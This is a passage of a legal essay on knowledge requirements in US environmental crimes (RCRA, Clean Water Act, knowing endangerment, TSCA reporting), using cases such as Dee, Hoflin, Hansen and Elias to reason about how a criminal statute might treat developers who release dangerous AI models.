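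Douglas Hoflin, the director of public works in Ocean Shores, Washington, had his staff bury 14 drums of leftover road paint at the town's sewage plant. The trial judge told the jury that to convict Hoflin, it had to find he knew the waste "had the potential to be harmful to others or to the environment", in other words, that it was not innocuous like water. In *United States v. Hoflin*, Judge Thompson (1989) approved the instruction, although it did not say Hoflin had to know the waste was "hazardous".

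The phrase "general hazardous character of the wastes" comes from Judge Sprouse (1990), in *United States v. Dee*. The defendants were three civilian engineers who worked on chemical weapons at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army base in Maryland. The trial judge had told the jury that the engineers had to know the substances were chemicals. Sprouse held that this instruction was wrong because the engineers also had to know the chemicals were hazardous. The convictions stood, however, because the evidence that they knew was so strong. Barrett and Clarke (1991), who had prosecuted the engineers, defended the decision as a correct reading of the statute in *Perspectives on the Knowledge Requirement of Section 6928(d) of RCRA*.

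A judge would make an equivalent error in an AI trial by telling the jury that the developer need only know it was releasing a language model. Most language models, like most chemicals, are fairly safe in ordinary use.

In *Hayes*, Kravitch set a slightly different standard, requiring the defendant to know "what the waste was", which in that case was a mixture of paint and solvent. The difference hardly matters for paint solvent, since nearly everyone who handles it knows that it burns. But a developer can know exactly what its model is, including its size and training data, without knowing what it can do, so the *Dee* standard is the better one to copy for models.

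Neither version specifies how hazardous the waste must be. RCRA defines hazardous waste as waste that may pose a "substantial" hazard when mishandled. The trial judge in *United States v. Laughlin*, a New York case, left that word out of the jury instructions. Judge Miner (1993) upheld the conviction but advised judges to include it in future. The word would matter more for AI, because a great many models have some potential to be harmful, and a jury applying the *Hoflin* instruction literally could find that almost any of their developers knew this.

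### How prosecutors proved it

Much of the evidence at Aberdeen came from warnings. In 1980 the engineers' plant took in 200 leaking canisters of dimethyl polysulfide, a possible ingredient for a chemical weapon that the Army cancelled by 1981. In May 1983 a safety inspector warned two of the engineers, Robert Lentz and Carl Gepp, that the roof might collapse and that they should move the chemical, but they did nothing. Four months later a corner of the building fell in and crushed several drums, and their contents ran into the floor drains. Employees complained about the smell for months before Gepp had the containers moved outside. He also ignored repeated reports of fumes and corroding containers among other leftover chemicals, some of which eventually became so unstable that clean-up crews had to blow them up.

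Base rules required staff to fill in a form, called a "hard card", for any waste they suspected was toxic or ignitable. All three engineers admitted that they knew of the rules and of RCRA itself.

Hoflin knew that the fire marshal had ordered the paint drums out of a building because they might explode. When he announced his plan to bury them, the head of the sewage plant warned that the plant could lose its water permit as a result. Hoflin said he would bury them anyway.

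The defendant in *United States v. Baytank (Houston), Inc* (1991, published in the Environmental Law Reporter) was a company near Houston that stored chemicals for shippers. Investigators took no samples from its drums. Prosecutors relied instead on the company's drum inventories, hazardous waste log and internal memos, along with photographs of rusted and leaking drums. For the storage tanks, they had the company's analyses of its wastewater.

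The New York defendant, Harris Goldman, co-owned a business that treated railway ties with creosote, a tar-based preservative. When its boiler failed in 1987, about 22,000 gallons of creosote-laden water accumulated in a rented tanker car. His plant manager and a consultant discussed two proper ways to dispose of it, but Goldman rejected both as too expensive. When he suggested spraying it along dirt roads from a truck, they told him that would be illegal. Eventually, at about three in the morning, he emptied the tanker onto the ground. The next day he threatened to fire any employee who reported it, and he had the spot covered with gravel. At trial he admitted knowing that the tanker had held hazardous waste, that the company had no disposal permit and that the dumping was illegal.

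Goldman thus knew everything the appeals court said he did not have to know to be convicted. The same is roughly true of the Aberdeen engineers, and Kravitch thought the evidence in *Hayes* contradicted the defendants' claims of ignorance. These opinions set a standard that is easy for prosecutors to meet, but they are weaker evidence of how judges would treat someone who really knew only that a substance was dangerous. The engineers and Hoflin received probation, while Goldman received three and a half years in prison and had to pay $607,868 in restitution.

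### Knowing that regulations classify the waste

Appeals courts have mostly held that a defendant does not need to know how the law classifies the waste. Hayes International refurbished aircraft in Birmingham, Alabama. Its employee L.H. Beasley arranged for a recycling firm, Performance Advantage, to take drained jet fuel along with waste paint and solvent. The recycler dumped or buried the paint waste, and officials later found about 600 drums at seven illegal sites.

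Beasley and the company said they had believed that the rules exempted any waste sent to a recycler, even if nobody recycled it. Kravitch treated this as a mistake of law, which was no defence. They also said they had believed that the recycler was actually recycling the waste. Kravitch treated this as a mistake of fact, because the rules at the time exempted waste that really was recycled, and she compared it to the mistake of an honest shipper who thinks acid is distilled water. But the jury could reject this claim, because the recycler had tried a load of paint waste and then asked to take only the fuel, and Beasley had answered that "he liked the deal the way it was; to take it all".

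The defendants relied on *Liparota*, the food stamp case. Kravitch distinguished it because RCRA, as worded, does not punish the knowing violation of a regulation, and because hazardous waste is dangerous.

Baytank's argument was more sympathetic, because the rule it claimed not to know was unintuitive. Under EPA's "mixture rule", adding any amount of certain listed wastes to other waste makes the whole mixture hazardous. The company's tanks held mostly rinse water and storm water, and acrylonitrile, a listed chemical, made up around 2 percent of some of them. Baytank wanted the jury to decide whether it knew that the regulations classified the contents as hazardous. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused. It had recently protected a defendant who thought his automatic weapon was semi-automatic, but that mistake was about the gun itself, while Baytank claimed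 to have misunderstood the rules. The quantities also weakened Baytank's case, since some tanks held 500 tons or more, and 2 percent of that could mean ten tons of acrylonitrile.

All these rulings came before *Staples* (1994), the modified-rifle case, which gave later defendants a new argument. The Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Kelley Technical Coatings* (1998), a case about a paint manufacturer's stored waste, and kept the older reading of RCRA.

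### Knowing that the permit is missing

The courts disagreed most about permits, drawing opposite conclusions from the same words. RCRA punishes people who dispose of waste "without a permit" and people who act "in *knowing* violation" of their permit. Only the second phrase repeats the requirement of knowledge.

Sloviter found it implausible that Congress would protect permit holders who unknowingly broke their permits' conditions but imprison people who did not know that they lacked a permit. She therefore read "knowingly" as applying to the whole offence. To convict the foreman and the service manager, prosecutors had to prove they knew that their company needed a permit and that it had none.

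Thompson thought Congress intended the contrast, because the second "knowing" would be unnecessary if the first "knowingly" already covered everything after it. He also saw a practical reason to treat permit holders better, since they have told EPA what they are doing, while people without permits keep the agency from monitoring them at all. Miner agreed with this reading and dismissed the contrary statement in *Johnson & Towers* as dicta, or remarks that were not necessary to the decision.

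Thompson's reading fits the text better, but it is harsh on junior employees, who may not know what permits their employer holds. Sloviter's reading may protect defendants less than it seems to, because she allowed juries to infer knowledge of the permit requirement from a defendant's responsible position in the company. A plant manager would have trouble persuading a jury that he didn't know about the requirement.

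| Case | That the waste is dangerous | That regulations classify it | That a permit is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson & Towers* (1984) | Yes | Must know that a permit was required | Yes |
| *Hayes* (1986), on transport | Must know what the waste is | No | Yes |
| *Hoflin* (1989) | Yes | No, by implication | No |
| *Dee* (1990) | Yes | No | Not squarely decided |
| *Baytank* (1991) | Yes | No | Apparently yes |
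| *Laughlin* (1993) | Yes | No | No |

The *Baytank* entry in the last column is uncertain because the court listed the lack of a permit among the facts a defendant must know, but nobody disputed that the company knew it had no permit.

### Transporters and other people's permits

Michael Speach was president of ENV, a company whose vans treated wastewater from electroplating businesses, leaving a hazardous by-product. A jury convicted him of transporting waste to a facility that had no storage permit. The trial judge had said that the government did not have to prove Speach knew the permit was missing.

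The Ninth Circuit reversed Speach's conviction, though it had decided *Hoflin* only three years earlier. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Speach* (1992), the majority worried about a transporter who relies in good faith on a fraudulent certificate from the recipient. Hoflin had buried waste at a site run by his own town, so he could have looked up whether it had a permit, whereas a driver delivering to someone else's site may have only the site owner's word. The dissenting judge thought *Hoflin* ruled out this reasoning.

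*Hayes*, which also concerned transport, had reached the same result but made knowledge easier for prosecutors to prove. A transporter who knows that he has not asked about the permit meets the knowledge requirement. A suspiciously good price can also be evidence of knowledge because, Kravitch reasoned, everyone knows proper disposal is expensive. Performance Advantage, the recycler, took the paint waste for free and paid 20 cents a gallon for the fuel. When Beasley asked what became of the waste, the recycler's employee said that for all he knew it could be "buried anywhere out there on a thousand acres".

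These cases suggest how a court might treat a company whose website hosts other companies' AI models. If a developer needs a licence and gives the host a forged one, the host resembles the transporter with the fraudulent certificate. If the host never asks for a licence, it looks more like Beasley.

### Knowledge and an executive's rank

MacDonald & Watson, a Rhode Island waste company, hauled ten truckloads of soil contaminated with toluene, an industrial solvent, from a chemical company in Boston to a lot in Providence. The lot had a permit for liquid hazardous waste and for soil contaminated with non-hazardous substances, but not for this soil. For the purposes of the offence, the First Circuit treated the lot as having no permit. A court could likewise treat a company licensed for one AI model as unlicensed if it released a different one.

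The president and owner, Eugene D'Allesandro, was closely involved in running the business. A consultant had warned him about two earlier shipments of toluene-contaminated soil, which the site could not legally accept. But the prosecutor conceded he had no direct evidence that D'Allesandro knew about the Boston shipments. The trial judge still let the jury convict him if he was an officer with direct responsibility for the activity and knew or believed that illegal activity "of the type alleged" had occurred.

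Campbell vacated the conviction. Courts had accepted that kind of responsibility as enough for some minor offences that require no knowledge, but Congress had written "knowingly" into this felony. An officer who knows of two illegal shipments does not necessarily know of a third, so the jury had to decide whether he knew. It could treat his position and the earlier warnings as evidence that he did, and it could convict him if he had deliberately avoided finding out. He might well have been convicted at a properly conducted trial, since he was a hands-on owner whom a consultant had warned twice.

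The employees who handled the job were in a worse position. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.*, one of them could be convicted because the jury could infer that he knew what the soil contained and that he either knew the permit did not cover it or willfully failed to find out.

### Knowing discharges under the Clean Water Act

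The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants into protected waters without a permit or in breach of one. Its felony provision punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" certain sections of the statute or a permit condition that implements them, and a first offence carries up to three years in prison. The wording resembles "knowingly violates any such regulation" in the acid case and raised the same dispute.

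Michael Weitzenhoff and Thomas Mariani managed a sewage treatment plant in Honolulu. Over 14 months in 1988 and 1989, they had employees pump partly treated sludge into the ocean, mostly at night, bypassing the plant's sampling equipment. The outfall was near a popular beach. The managers said they believed their permit allowed the discharges as part of maintaining the plant.

In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that the managers' belief that their permit allowed the discharge was irrelevant. The government had to prove that they knew they were discharging the sludge, but not that they knew this violated the permit. The court treated the crime as a public welfare offence, reasoning that anyone who dumps sewage should realise that it may endanger the public. Weitzenhoff received 21 months in prison and Mariani received 33.

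The full court declined to rehear the case, and Judge Kleinfeld dissented with four colleagues. He argued that discharging treated waste is a sewage plant's ordinary work, authorised by its permit, and is criminal only when it breaches that permit. On the majority's reading, an operator who made an honest mistake about a complicated permit could go to prison. Kleinfeld relied on *Staples*, which the Supreme Court decided after the panel's original ruling.

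Kleinfeld's dissent has the stronger argument about honest operators, but these managers were poor examples. They routed the discharge around the sampling equipment, which people who believe their permit allows a discharge do not usually do. *Ruan*, the opioid case, has since strengthened that argument, because the doctors' knowledge that the drugs were dangerous was not enough to convict them.

A defendant who mistook the substance for something else has a stronger defense. Attique Ahmad owned a petrol station in Conroe, Texas, where water had leaked into an underground fuel tank. He rented a pump and pumped out thousands of gallons of liquid, mostly gasoline, which ran into the sewers and a creek. Officials evacuated nearby schools because of the risk of explosion. Ahmad said he thought he was pumping out water.

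The trial judge's instructions allowed the jury to convict Ahmad without deciding whether he knew the liquid was gasoline. In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), the Fifth Circuit reversed, holding that "knowingly" applied to the facts that made up each element of the offence. It also doubted that a felony with a sentence of several years belonged among the public welfare offences. Even under the acid case, Ahmad would have had a defence if the jury believed him, because he claimed almost the same mistake as the shipper in Justice Douglas's example, who thought his acid was distilled water.

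In *United States v. Lucero* (2021), James Lucero had charged trucking companies to dump dirt and construction debris on land near San Francisco Bay. The land included wetlands, which can count as "waters of the United States" under the statute, but Lucero dumped during a drought and said the ground looked dry. The Ninth Circuit held that he had to know he was discharging material into water, but not that the water met the legal definition of "waters of the United States", which lawyers and agencies have disputed for decades. The court reversed his convictions because the jury had not considered whether he knew he was discharging into water.

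*Lucero* draws a useful distinction for AI statutes. The government must prove that a person knew the physical fact on which the legal category depends, but not that he understood the category. Separating the fact from the category is difficult, and it is harder for a model's capabilities than for water.

### Negligent discharges

The Clean Water Act also makes negligent violations a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison for a first offence. An earlier version of the statute put willful and negligent discharges in a single offence. Under that version, according to the Environmental Law Reporter text of *Baytank*, the jury had to list the dates of illegal discharges from the testimony and decide for each whether the defendant had acted willfully or negligently. For the 1985 discharges, it found that the company and two of its managers had acted willfully but that its technical manager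 had only been negligent.

Edward Hanousek supervised rock quarrying beside a railway in Alaska. An oil pipeline ran along the site, much of it uncovered. In 1994 a contractor's backhoe operator struck the pipe while trying to clear a fallen rock from the track, spilling heating oil into the Skagway River. Hanousek was off duty at home, but a jury convicted him of negligently discharging oil, and he received six months in prison.

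In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the defendant argued that a crime should require gross negligence, the Model Penal Code's standard. The Ninth Circuit held that ordinary negligence, the standard in civil suits, was enough. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice O'Connor, wanted the Supreme Court to take the case. He objected to treating the Clean Water Act as a public welfare statute and warned that the decision exposed construction workers to prison for accidents in ordinary industrial work.

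A legislature could give an AI statute the same two levels. A company that released a model knowing it had a dangerous capability would commit the felony, and one that carelessly failed to discover the capability would commit the misdemeanour. This would remove much of the advantage of not testing. After *Hanousek*, though, the legislature should specify whether it means ordinary or gross negligence, because a court may otherwise assume ordinary negligence.

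### Executive Order 14294

On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which discourages criminal prosecution under federal regulations of people who did not know they were doing anything unlawful. According to the order, prosecution is most appropriate for those who know, or can be presumed to know, what a regulation requires and choose not to comply, causing or risking substantial public harm. The order also says that agencies should consider civil enforcement first for strict liability offences.

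The order gave EPA and other agencies 45 days to publish guidance on how they would handle such offences, including when they would refer cases to the Justice Department. Relevant factors include the harm, the possible gain, the person's specialised knowledge and any evidence that they were aware they were acting unlawfully. Agencies also had a year to list every criminal offence in their regulations, with its penalties and required mental state. New rules with criminal penalties should specify the mental state required for each element, and the agencies must work with the Attorney General to decide whether to adopt a default.

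In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard emissions diagnostics, though civil enforcement would continue. It spoke of avoiding overcriminalisation, which the order also addresses.

The order cannot change what a statute means, and a defendant cannot rely on it in court. *Dee* and *Weitzenhoff* remain good law where they applied before. But the order does change which cases prosecutors are likely to bring. They would still want to prosecute someone like Goldman, who had been told that dumping was illegal and did it at night, but would be much less interested in someone who knew only the general character of a substance. The phrase "can be presumed to know" still allows them to prosecute large companies in regulated industries.

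If an agency wrote the capability threshold for AI models, the order's drafting instructions would help, because the rule would have to specify whether the developer must know that its model crosses the threshold. But the order exempts the enforcement of rules related to national security and defence, and a rule about models that help people build weapons could easily fall under that exemption.

### The invented developer as a polluter

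Under the hazardous waste decisions, the hypothetical developer's test results would prove that it knew its model's general character. Its belief that the model fell below the statutory threshold would not be a defence.

The closest parallel is a dispute over flash points at Aberdeen. Dimethyl polysulfide was not on EPA's list, so it was hazardous waste only if its flash point was below 140°F. A defence witness had measured flash points of 154°F to 163°F. The government produced a manufacturer's data sheet that gave 104°F, testimony about another that gave 124°F, and the hard card on which Gepp himself had put the figure between 61°F and 100°F. Sprouse found this ample evidence that the chemical was hazardous. The jury had to decide whether the flash point was actually below 140°F, but not whether the engineers thought it was.

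By that reasoning, a developer that mismeasured its model would be as guilty as one that misread the statute. That is harsher than *Staples*, which would treat the mismeasurement as a defence. The developer would do better to cite *Ahmad* and *Lucero* and argue that a model's true score on a biology test is a fact, like the presence of water, and that only the label "covered model" is a matter of law. Prosecutors would answer that Ahmad thought he was pumping something harmless, whereas the developer knew its model was dangerous and was wrong only about how dangerous.

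If the statute also required a licence, then under *Hoflin* prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer knew it had none. I expect courts to be less willing to follow *Hoflin* on this point than on knowledge of danger.

Thompson stressed that hazardous waste typically has no value and is expensive to dispose of safely, which tempts its owners to dump it. But capable AI models are valuable, and companies routinely release them lawfully. A company that honestly believed it had the right licence would be more like the doctors in *Ruan* than like Hoflin, who disposed of drums of paint.

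## Knowing endangerment: when the law asks about harm to people

Prosecutors charging an ordinary hazardous waste violation do not have to prove that the defendant expected anyone to get hurt. In 1995 Cooney and colleagues argued that courts had almost eliminated the need to prove a guilty mind, since prosecutors could establish a basic case by showing that a violation occurred and that the defendant was aware of its actions. RCRA also contains a much more serious felony, knowing endangerment, for people who break the waste rules knowing that they are putting someone in serious danger.

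### The offence and its penalties

Under 42 U.S.C. §6928(e), prosecutors must first prove an ordinary violation, such as storing hazardous waste without a permit. They must also prove that the defendant knew at the time that the violation put another person in "imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury." Nobody has to be injured. An injury may give the judge grounds for a longer sentence, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2007 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2007).

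Knowing endangerment carries up to 15 years in prison and a $250,000 fine for an individual, and a fine of up to $1 million for an organisation. Handling waste without a permit carries up to five years in prison, and most record-keeping offences carry up to two. The main difference between endangerment and these ordinary violations is the prison term, because fines for ordinary violations can reach $50,000 a day and can exceed an individual's maximum fine for endangerment after six days.

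The 1980 version of the offence required "unjustifiable and inexcusable disregard for human life" or "extreme indifference to human life". It carried at most two years in prison, or five in cases of extreme indifference. The amendment notes in govinfo's *Federal enforcement* show that Congress deleted both phrases in 1984, which made the offence easier to prove, and raised the maximum to 15 years.

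### What counts as knowing

Congress left "knowingly" undefined for ordinary violations but defined it for endangerment, in §6928(f). A person knows his conduct if he is aware of its nature, and knows an existing circumstance if he is aware of it or believes it exists. He knows a result if he realises or believes that his conduct is "substantially certain" to put someone in danger of death or serious injury.

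The result in that last definition is danger, not injury. Someone who forces a colleague to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers expects the colleague to survive but is certain that the colleague is in danger. A defendant can therefore commit knowing endangerment while thinking that everyone will probably be fine.

To prove what an individual defendant knew, prosecutors must show his own "actual awareness or actual belief" and cannot attribute to him what somebody else knew. A chemist's knowledge of a toxic leak does not make the plant manager guilty if the manager never heard about it. This limit applies only to human defendants, so prosecutors can still try to prove a company's knowledge through its employees under the ordinary rules of corporate liability.

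Prosecutors may rely on circumstantial evidence, such as proof that the defendant took "affirmative steps to shield himself" from the facts. In *Global-Tech*, the deep fryer case, the Supreme Court treated willful blindness as a form of knowledge, but under §6928(f) deliberate avoidance is only evidence from which a jury may infer actual awareness or belief. This is close to what Justice Kennedy wanted in his *Global-Tech* dissent. Jurors might decide that an executive who told his staff not to send him test results already knew what the results were. If they think he only suspected, the statute's wording favours acquittal.

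Consent is also a defence under the statute if the defendant shows that the endangered person agreed to the conduct and that the danger was a reasonably foreseeable hazard of a job, or of medical treatment or an experiment whose risks the person knew. The statute defines "serious bodily injury" to include unconsciousness, extreme pain and the lasting impairment of a mental faculty, but it does not define "imminent".

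### Protex: workers who cleaned chemical drums

In *U.S. v. Protex Industries, Inc.* (1989), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reviewed the first conviction under the provision. Protex bought used 55-gallon drums, many of which had held toxic chemicals, and cleaned and repainted them to ship its own products. The court called its safety measures for the workers "woefully inadequate". A jury convicted the company on 16 of 19 counts, including three for endangering three employees.

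Government experts testified that two of the three men certainly had a form of solvent poisoning that alters personality and impulse control but goes away once exposure ends. The two might also have had a permanent form that damages memory and learning. The third man showed no provable illness, but all three had a permanently higher risk of cancer.

Protex argued on appeal that the danger was not serious or imminent enough, rather than that it had been unaware of the danger. It said the milder poisoning was reversible and any cancer would develop at some unknown future time. The court replied that this argument showed "callousness", and that the men had been in danger of serious injury and had actually suffered it.

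The company also objected to the jury instruction defining "imminent danger" as conditions that "could reasonably be expected" to cause death or serious injury. The court rejected the claim that the instruction made the offence unconstitutionally vague, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Protex Indus* (1989). The instruction resembles a definition in the federal mine safety statute, as quoted by FMSHRC, the commission that hears mine safety disputes. But the mining definition covers only harm that could be expected before the mine operator can fix the problem, and without such a time limit the word "imminent" adds little to "danger".

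As a company, Protex could not go to prison, but it faced a fine of up to $1 million on each endangerment count.

### Hansen: a flooded chemical plant

In *United States v. Hansen* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions of three managers of a plant in Brunswick, Georgia. The plant used mercury to make bleach, acid and caustic soda, an alkali that burns skin. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in 1991, and maintenance money ran short. Wastewater containing mercury and caustic soda spread across the floors of two production halls, and workers waded into it to repair pumps. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made the company build wooden walkways above the water.

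The defendants were Christian Hansen, who founded the parent company; his son Randall, who became interim chief executive in 1993; and Alfred Taylor, who managed the plant for part of that year. They said they may have known that such plants are dangerous, but did not know their waste violations were putting anyone in imminent danger.

The evidence against them was extensive. In 1988 federal health researchers had told Taylor that workers had "extremely high" levels of mercury in their bodies. Twenty-three workers had to leave the production halls in the spring of 1993 because of their mercury levels. Taylor knew that drums of mercury waste in the basement were giving off fumes, and he had written to Randall that the plant needed repairs "to avert severe safety and environmental problems". Randall received daily reports on the plant and knew about the water, though he testified that he thought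 the walkways were an acceptable solution. A union representative had complained to all three men.

The workers had not accepted the danger as part of the job. Nine of them refused to repair a pump beneath a flooded hall, and the company suspended them for it. A manager from the company's sister plant in North Carolina testified that conditions at that plant were not like this.

Christian Hansen received nine years in prison, Taylor six and a half, and Randall just under four. These sentences also covered other crimes, from 19 counts for Taylor to 40 for Christian Hansen.

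Taylor is the most sympathetic of the three, because he had recommended closing the plant, at least until the company could rebuild one of the halls. Randall later told him, "They won't let me do it." The Eleventh Circuit quoted a 1979 Senate report on the need to protect people who make "difficult business judgments" without the required knowledge. But Taylor's warnings counted against him because they proved he had that knowledge. A safety manager at an AI company who warned in writing that a model would endanger people, and then helped release it, could face the same problem.

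### Elias: a worker in a cyanide tank

Allen Elias owned a fertiliser company near Soda Springs, Idaho. In August 1996 he wanted to store sulfuric acid in a 25,000-gallon tank that still held one to two tons of hardened sludge from a cyanide process he had patented. He ordered four employees to clean out the tank. One of them repeatedly asked for safety equipment, but Elias provided none, and two men climbed in wearing ordinary work clothes.

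The employees came out with sore throats, an early symptom of cyanide exposure, and told Elias the next morning. He promised to get the equipment but sent them back in without it. About 45 minutes later Scott Dominguez, who was 20, collapsed. Rescuers needed nearly an hour to get him out through the tank's only manhole, which was 22 inches wide. He suffered permanent brain damage. When the fire chief and then the doctor asked whether there could be cyanide in the tank, Elias said no.

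A jury convicted Elias of knowing endangerment, two illegal disposals of waste and a false statement about a safety permit, which he had backdated. In *United States v. Elias* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found ample proof of knowledge. Elias had put the cyanide in the tank himself, and OSHA had told him on earlier occasions that similar safety failures created a "substantial probability of death or serious physical harm". His later denials also counted against him. The court saw no evidence that Dominguez had consented, because he testified that he had not known about the cyanide, and his colleagues' suspicions did not show otherwise.

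Elias was sentenced to 17 years in prison, a record according to the Department of Justice's *Idaho Man Given Longest-Ever Sentence for Environmental Crime* (2000). The total exceeded the 15-year maximum for endangerment because the judge added part of the punishment for the other counts consecutively. The appeals court unanimously upheld the prison term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prison Term for Exposing Employee to Poison Upheld* (2001). The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Elias* (2001) reports that the court vacated an order to pay $6.3 million in restitution.

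Elias also argued that the definition of his waste was too vague, because it covered cyanide waste that can give off enough toxic gas "to present a danger to human health" but did not specify how much gas was enough. Judge Nelson (2001), in *United States of America, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Allen Elias, Defendant-appellant*, answered that the rule governed specialists. Anyone in the industry who knew that the tank had held cyanide, and whose workers had fallen ill around it, would have known that it was dangerous. An AI statute that described dangerous capabilities without a numerical threshold might survive a similar challenge from a large developer.

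The two appeals courts described the required knowledge differently. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Elias knew with substantial certainty that the waste "would cause death or serious bodily injury", although the statute requires only substantial certainty of danger. The Eleventh Circuit approved the *Hansen* jury instruction because it required knowledge that the violations "could cause imminent danger", a weaker standard than the statute's. The difference probably did not matter to these defendants, because there was so much evidence against them, but it could decide a case about an AI model.

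### The water and air statutes

The Clean Water Act has an almost identical endangerment offence, which requires that the danger come from the violation itself. In *United States v. Borowski* (1992), workers at a metal-plating business had handled dangerous chemicals while pouring them into sinks that drained to a public sewer. The First Circuit reversed the owner's convictions because the workers were in danger before the chemicals reached the sewer, and the statute regulated only what happened from that point on.

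The Clean Air Act covers releases of listed hazardous substances into the outside air. Prosecutors do not have to prove a separate violation, but a release that complies with an emissions standard or permit is not a crime. The Act also punishes people who negligently release such a substance and negligently put someone in imminent danger.

| Statute | Negligence | Knowing violation | Knowing endangerment |
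|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA | No such crime | Up to 2 or 5 years | Up to 15 years |
| Clean Water Act | Up to 1 year | Up to 3 years | Up to 15 years |
| Clean Air Act | Up to 1 year, if the release endangers someone | Up to 5 years for most violations | Up to 15 years |

These are the maximum prison terms for a first offence. In *The Prosecution of Corporations and Corporate Officers for Environmental Crimes*, Hodson, McGiffer and Bayardi note that a company can also be fined up to $1 million for endangerment under the Clean Water Act.

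An AI statute could follow the Clean Air Act and make it a crime to endanger people by releasing a model, while exempting developers that comply with their licences. Prosecutors would not need to prove a licence violation first.

### Known workers and unknown users

Elias knew which workers he had sent into the tank and what was in it, and they told him it was hurting them. The Georgia managers had similar evidence of harm from urine tests and a union representative. When the people in danger are employees at a known site, their complaints and medical records are strong evidence of what their managers knew.

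The nearest AI equivalent would be a company that had contractors follow a model's chemical instructions in a laboratory without telling them what they were making. A public release is very different because the developer does not know who will use the model or whom they might attack, and the victims have no reason to complain before they are attacked.

The statute requires only danger to "another person", so not knowing who the victims would be should not be a defence. A company that dumped explosive waste beside a busy road would endanger drivers it did not know.

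The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. RCRA's civil provision, in govinfo's *Imminent hazard*, lets EPA sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment", so possible endangerment is enough. But in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court read "imminent", in a neighbouring provision with the same phrase, to mean that the danger threatens to occur immediately. The criminal offence does not include the word "may", and courts usually read criminal statutes more narrowly.

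Prosecutors could argue that the danger begins as soon as the weights are public, even if the attack comes later, because the developer cannot recall them. *Protex* supports this argument a little, since experts in that case testified about cancers that might take years to appear. But the drum workers had already breathed in the solvents, whereas after a model release someone still has to download the weights, decide to attack, obtain materials and succeed.

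Those steps also make it hard to prove that the developer was "substantially certain" of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release creates a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people in a country of 300 million. The expected death toll is 100, far more than in any of the waste cases. Yet each resident's chance of dying is about one in three million, and it would be odd to say that any of them is in imminent danger. The offence was designed for large risks to a few people rather than the small risk to everyone that a dangerous model may create.

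The offence fits a hosted model better than one with published weights when staff read a user's conversations, see that he is preparing an attack and let him carry on. They then know of a particular danger while it is developing. If the developer had published the weights, its staff would never have seen those conversations.

A legislature could replace "imminent danger" with "a substantial increase in the risk of mass casualties". That would cover many more releases, but "substantial" would need a definition, because even a useful textbook raises the risk slightly. A 15-year sentence would also be harder to justify, since a developer can know it has raised the risk and still reasonably think no attack will happen.

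### The invented developer and danger to people

Suppose an AI statute copied RCRA's endangerment offence and the hypothetical developer had released its model without a required permit. Under the hazardous waste decisions, the developer's mistaken belief about the capability threshold would probably not be a defence to the ordinary offence.

The developer would probably be acquitted of knowing endangerment. Its tests showed that the model could help a novice with dangerous biology, but not that anyone was about to use it that way. The developer knew of no malicious user, and the attack came a year later. That attack might persuade a jury that the release was dangerous, but a conviction requires that the developer knew of an imminent danger when it published the weights.

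The case would be stronger if a security team had warned before the release that a particular group was waiting for the weights and already had the materials for an attack. If the warning never reached the chief executive, prosecutors could not attribute the team's knowledge to her, though they could still charge the company. If she had told the team to stop sending her such warnings, the jury could treat that as evidence that she already knew.

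## The Toxic Substances Control Act: reporting what is learned about a chemical

A charge of knowing endangerment requires proof that the defendant knew people were in imminent danger. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires chemical companies to act much earlier. A company that obtains good evidence of a serious risk from its product must tell EPA, and it breaks the law by keeping quiet even if nobody falls ill. EPA explained in its 2003 guidance that Congress wanted to stop companies from withholding information that would have revealed hazards much sooner.

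### Who must report

The reporting duty in section 8(e) applies to anyone who "manufactures, processes, or distributes in commerce" a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". That person must "immediately inform" EPA's Administrator, unless the Administrator already has the information.

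Making a chemical for product research counts as manufacturing it, so the duty to report can begin before the product reaches the market. Independent laboratories and consultants don't have this duty, according to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a set of questions and answers. The company that hired them has to report what they find. An AI law on this pattern would put the duty on the developer, not on an outside firm that ran its capability evaluations.

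EPA reads the duty to report as covering a company's individual officers and employees who can understand what the information means. The company can relieve most of them of this duty by setting up an internal procedure. Under the procedure, the company must tell staff what to submit and to whom, and must later tell them in writing whether it passed their report on to EPA. If it did not, they can go to the agency themselves, and the Act protects them when they do. The executives in charge of reporting stay personally liable even if the company has such a procedure.

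### When a company "obtains" information

EPA considers that a person obtains information when they first possess it or know of it, and that a company obtains it as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information does. If a staff toxicologist sees tumours in the test rats, the company has the information that day, even if no manager ever sees the results. Under RCRA's endangerment offence, by contrast, individuals are responsible only for what they knew themselves.

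EPA also counts information that a "prudent person similarly situated" could reasonably be expected to have, which is close to a "reason to know" standard. The agency says companies need not search for information or make extraordinary efforts to get it, but that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse. The line between not searching and deliberately avoiding information is not obvious. A company that never commissions a cancer study has no study to report, but it has probably broken the law if it receives a finished study and leaves it unread.

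EPA's guidance does not bind companies, and Congress wrote "obtains", not "should have obtained". A court could therefore reject the prudent-person reading if the company never had the information. A court seems less likely to reject the rule about employees, because a company has obtained a result, in any ordinary sense, once its own scientist has produced and understood it.

### How much evidence is enough

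In a draft of its first policy statement, EPA wanted companies to report information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Many commenters doubted that the Act allowed this, and EPA dropped the phrase from the final version in 1978. But it stressed that companies must report once the evidence reasonably supports the conclusion that there is a substantial risk, which can be well before the evidence proves it.

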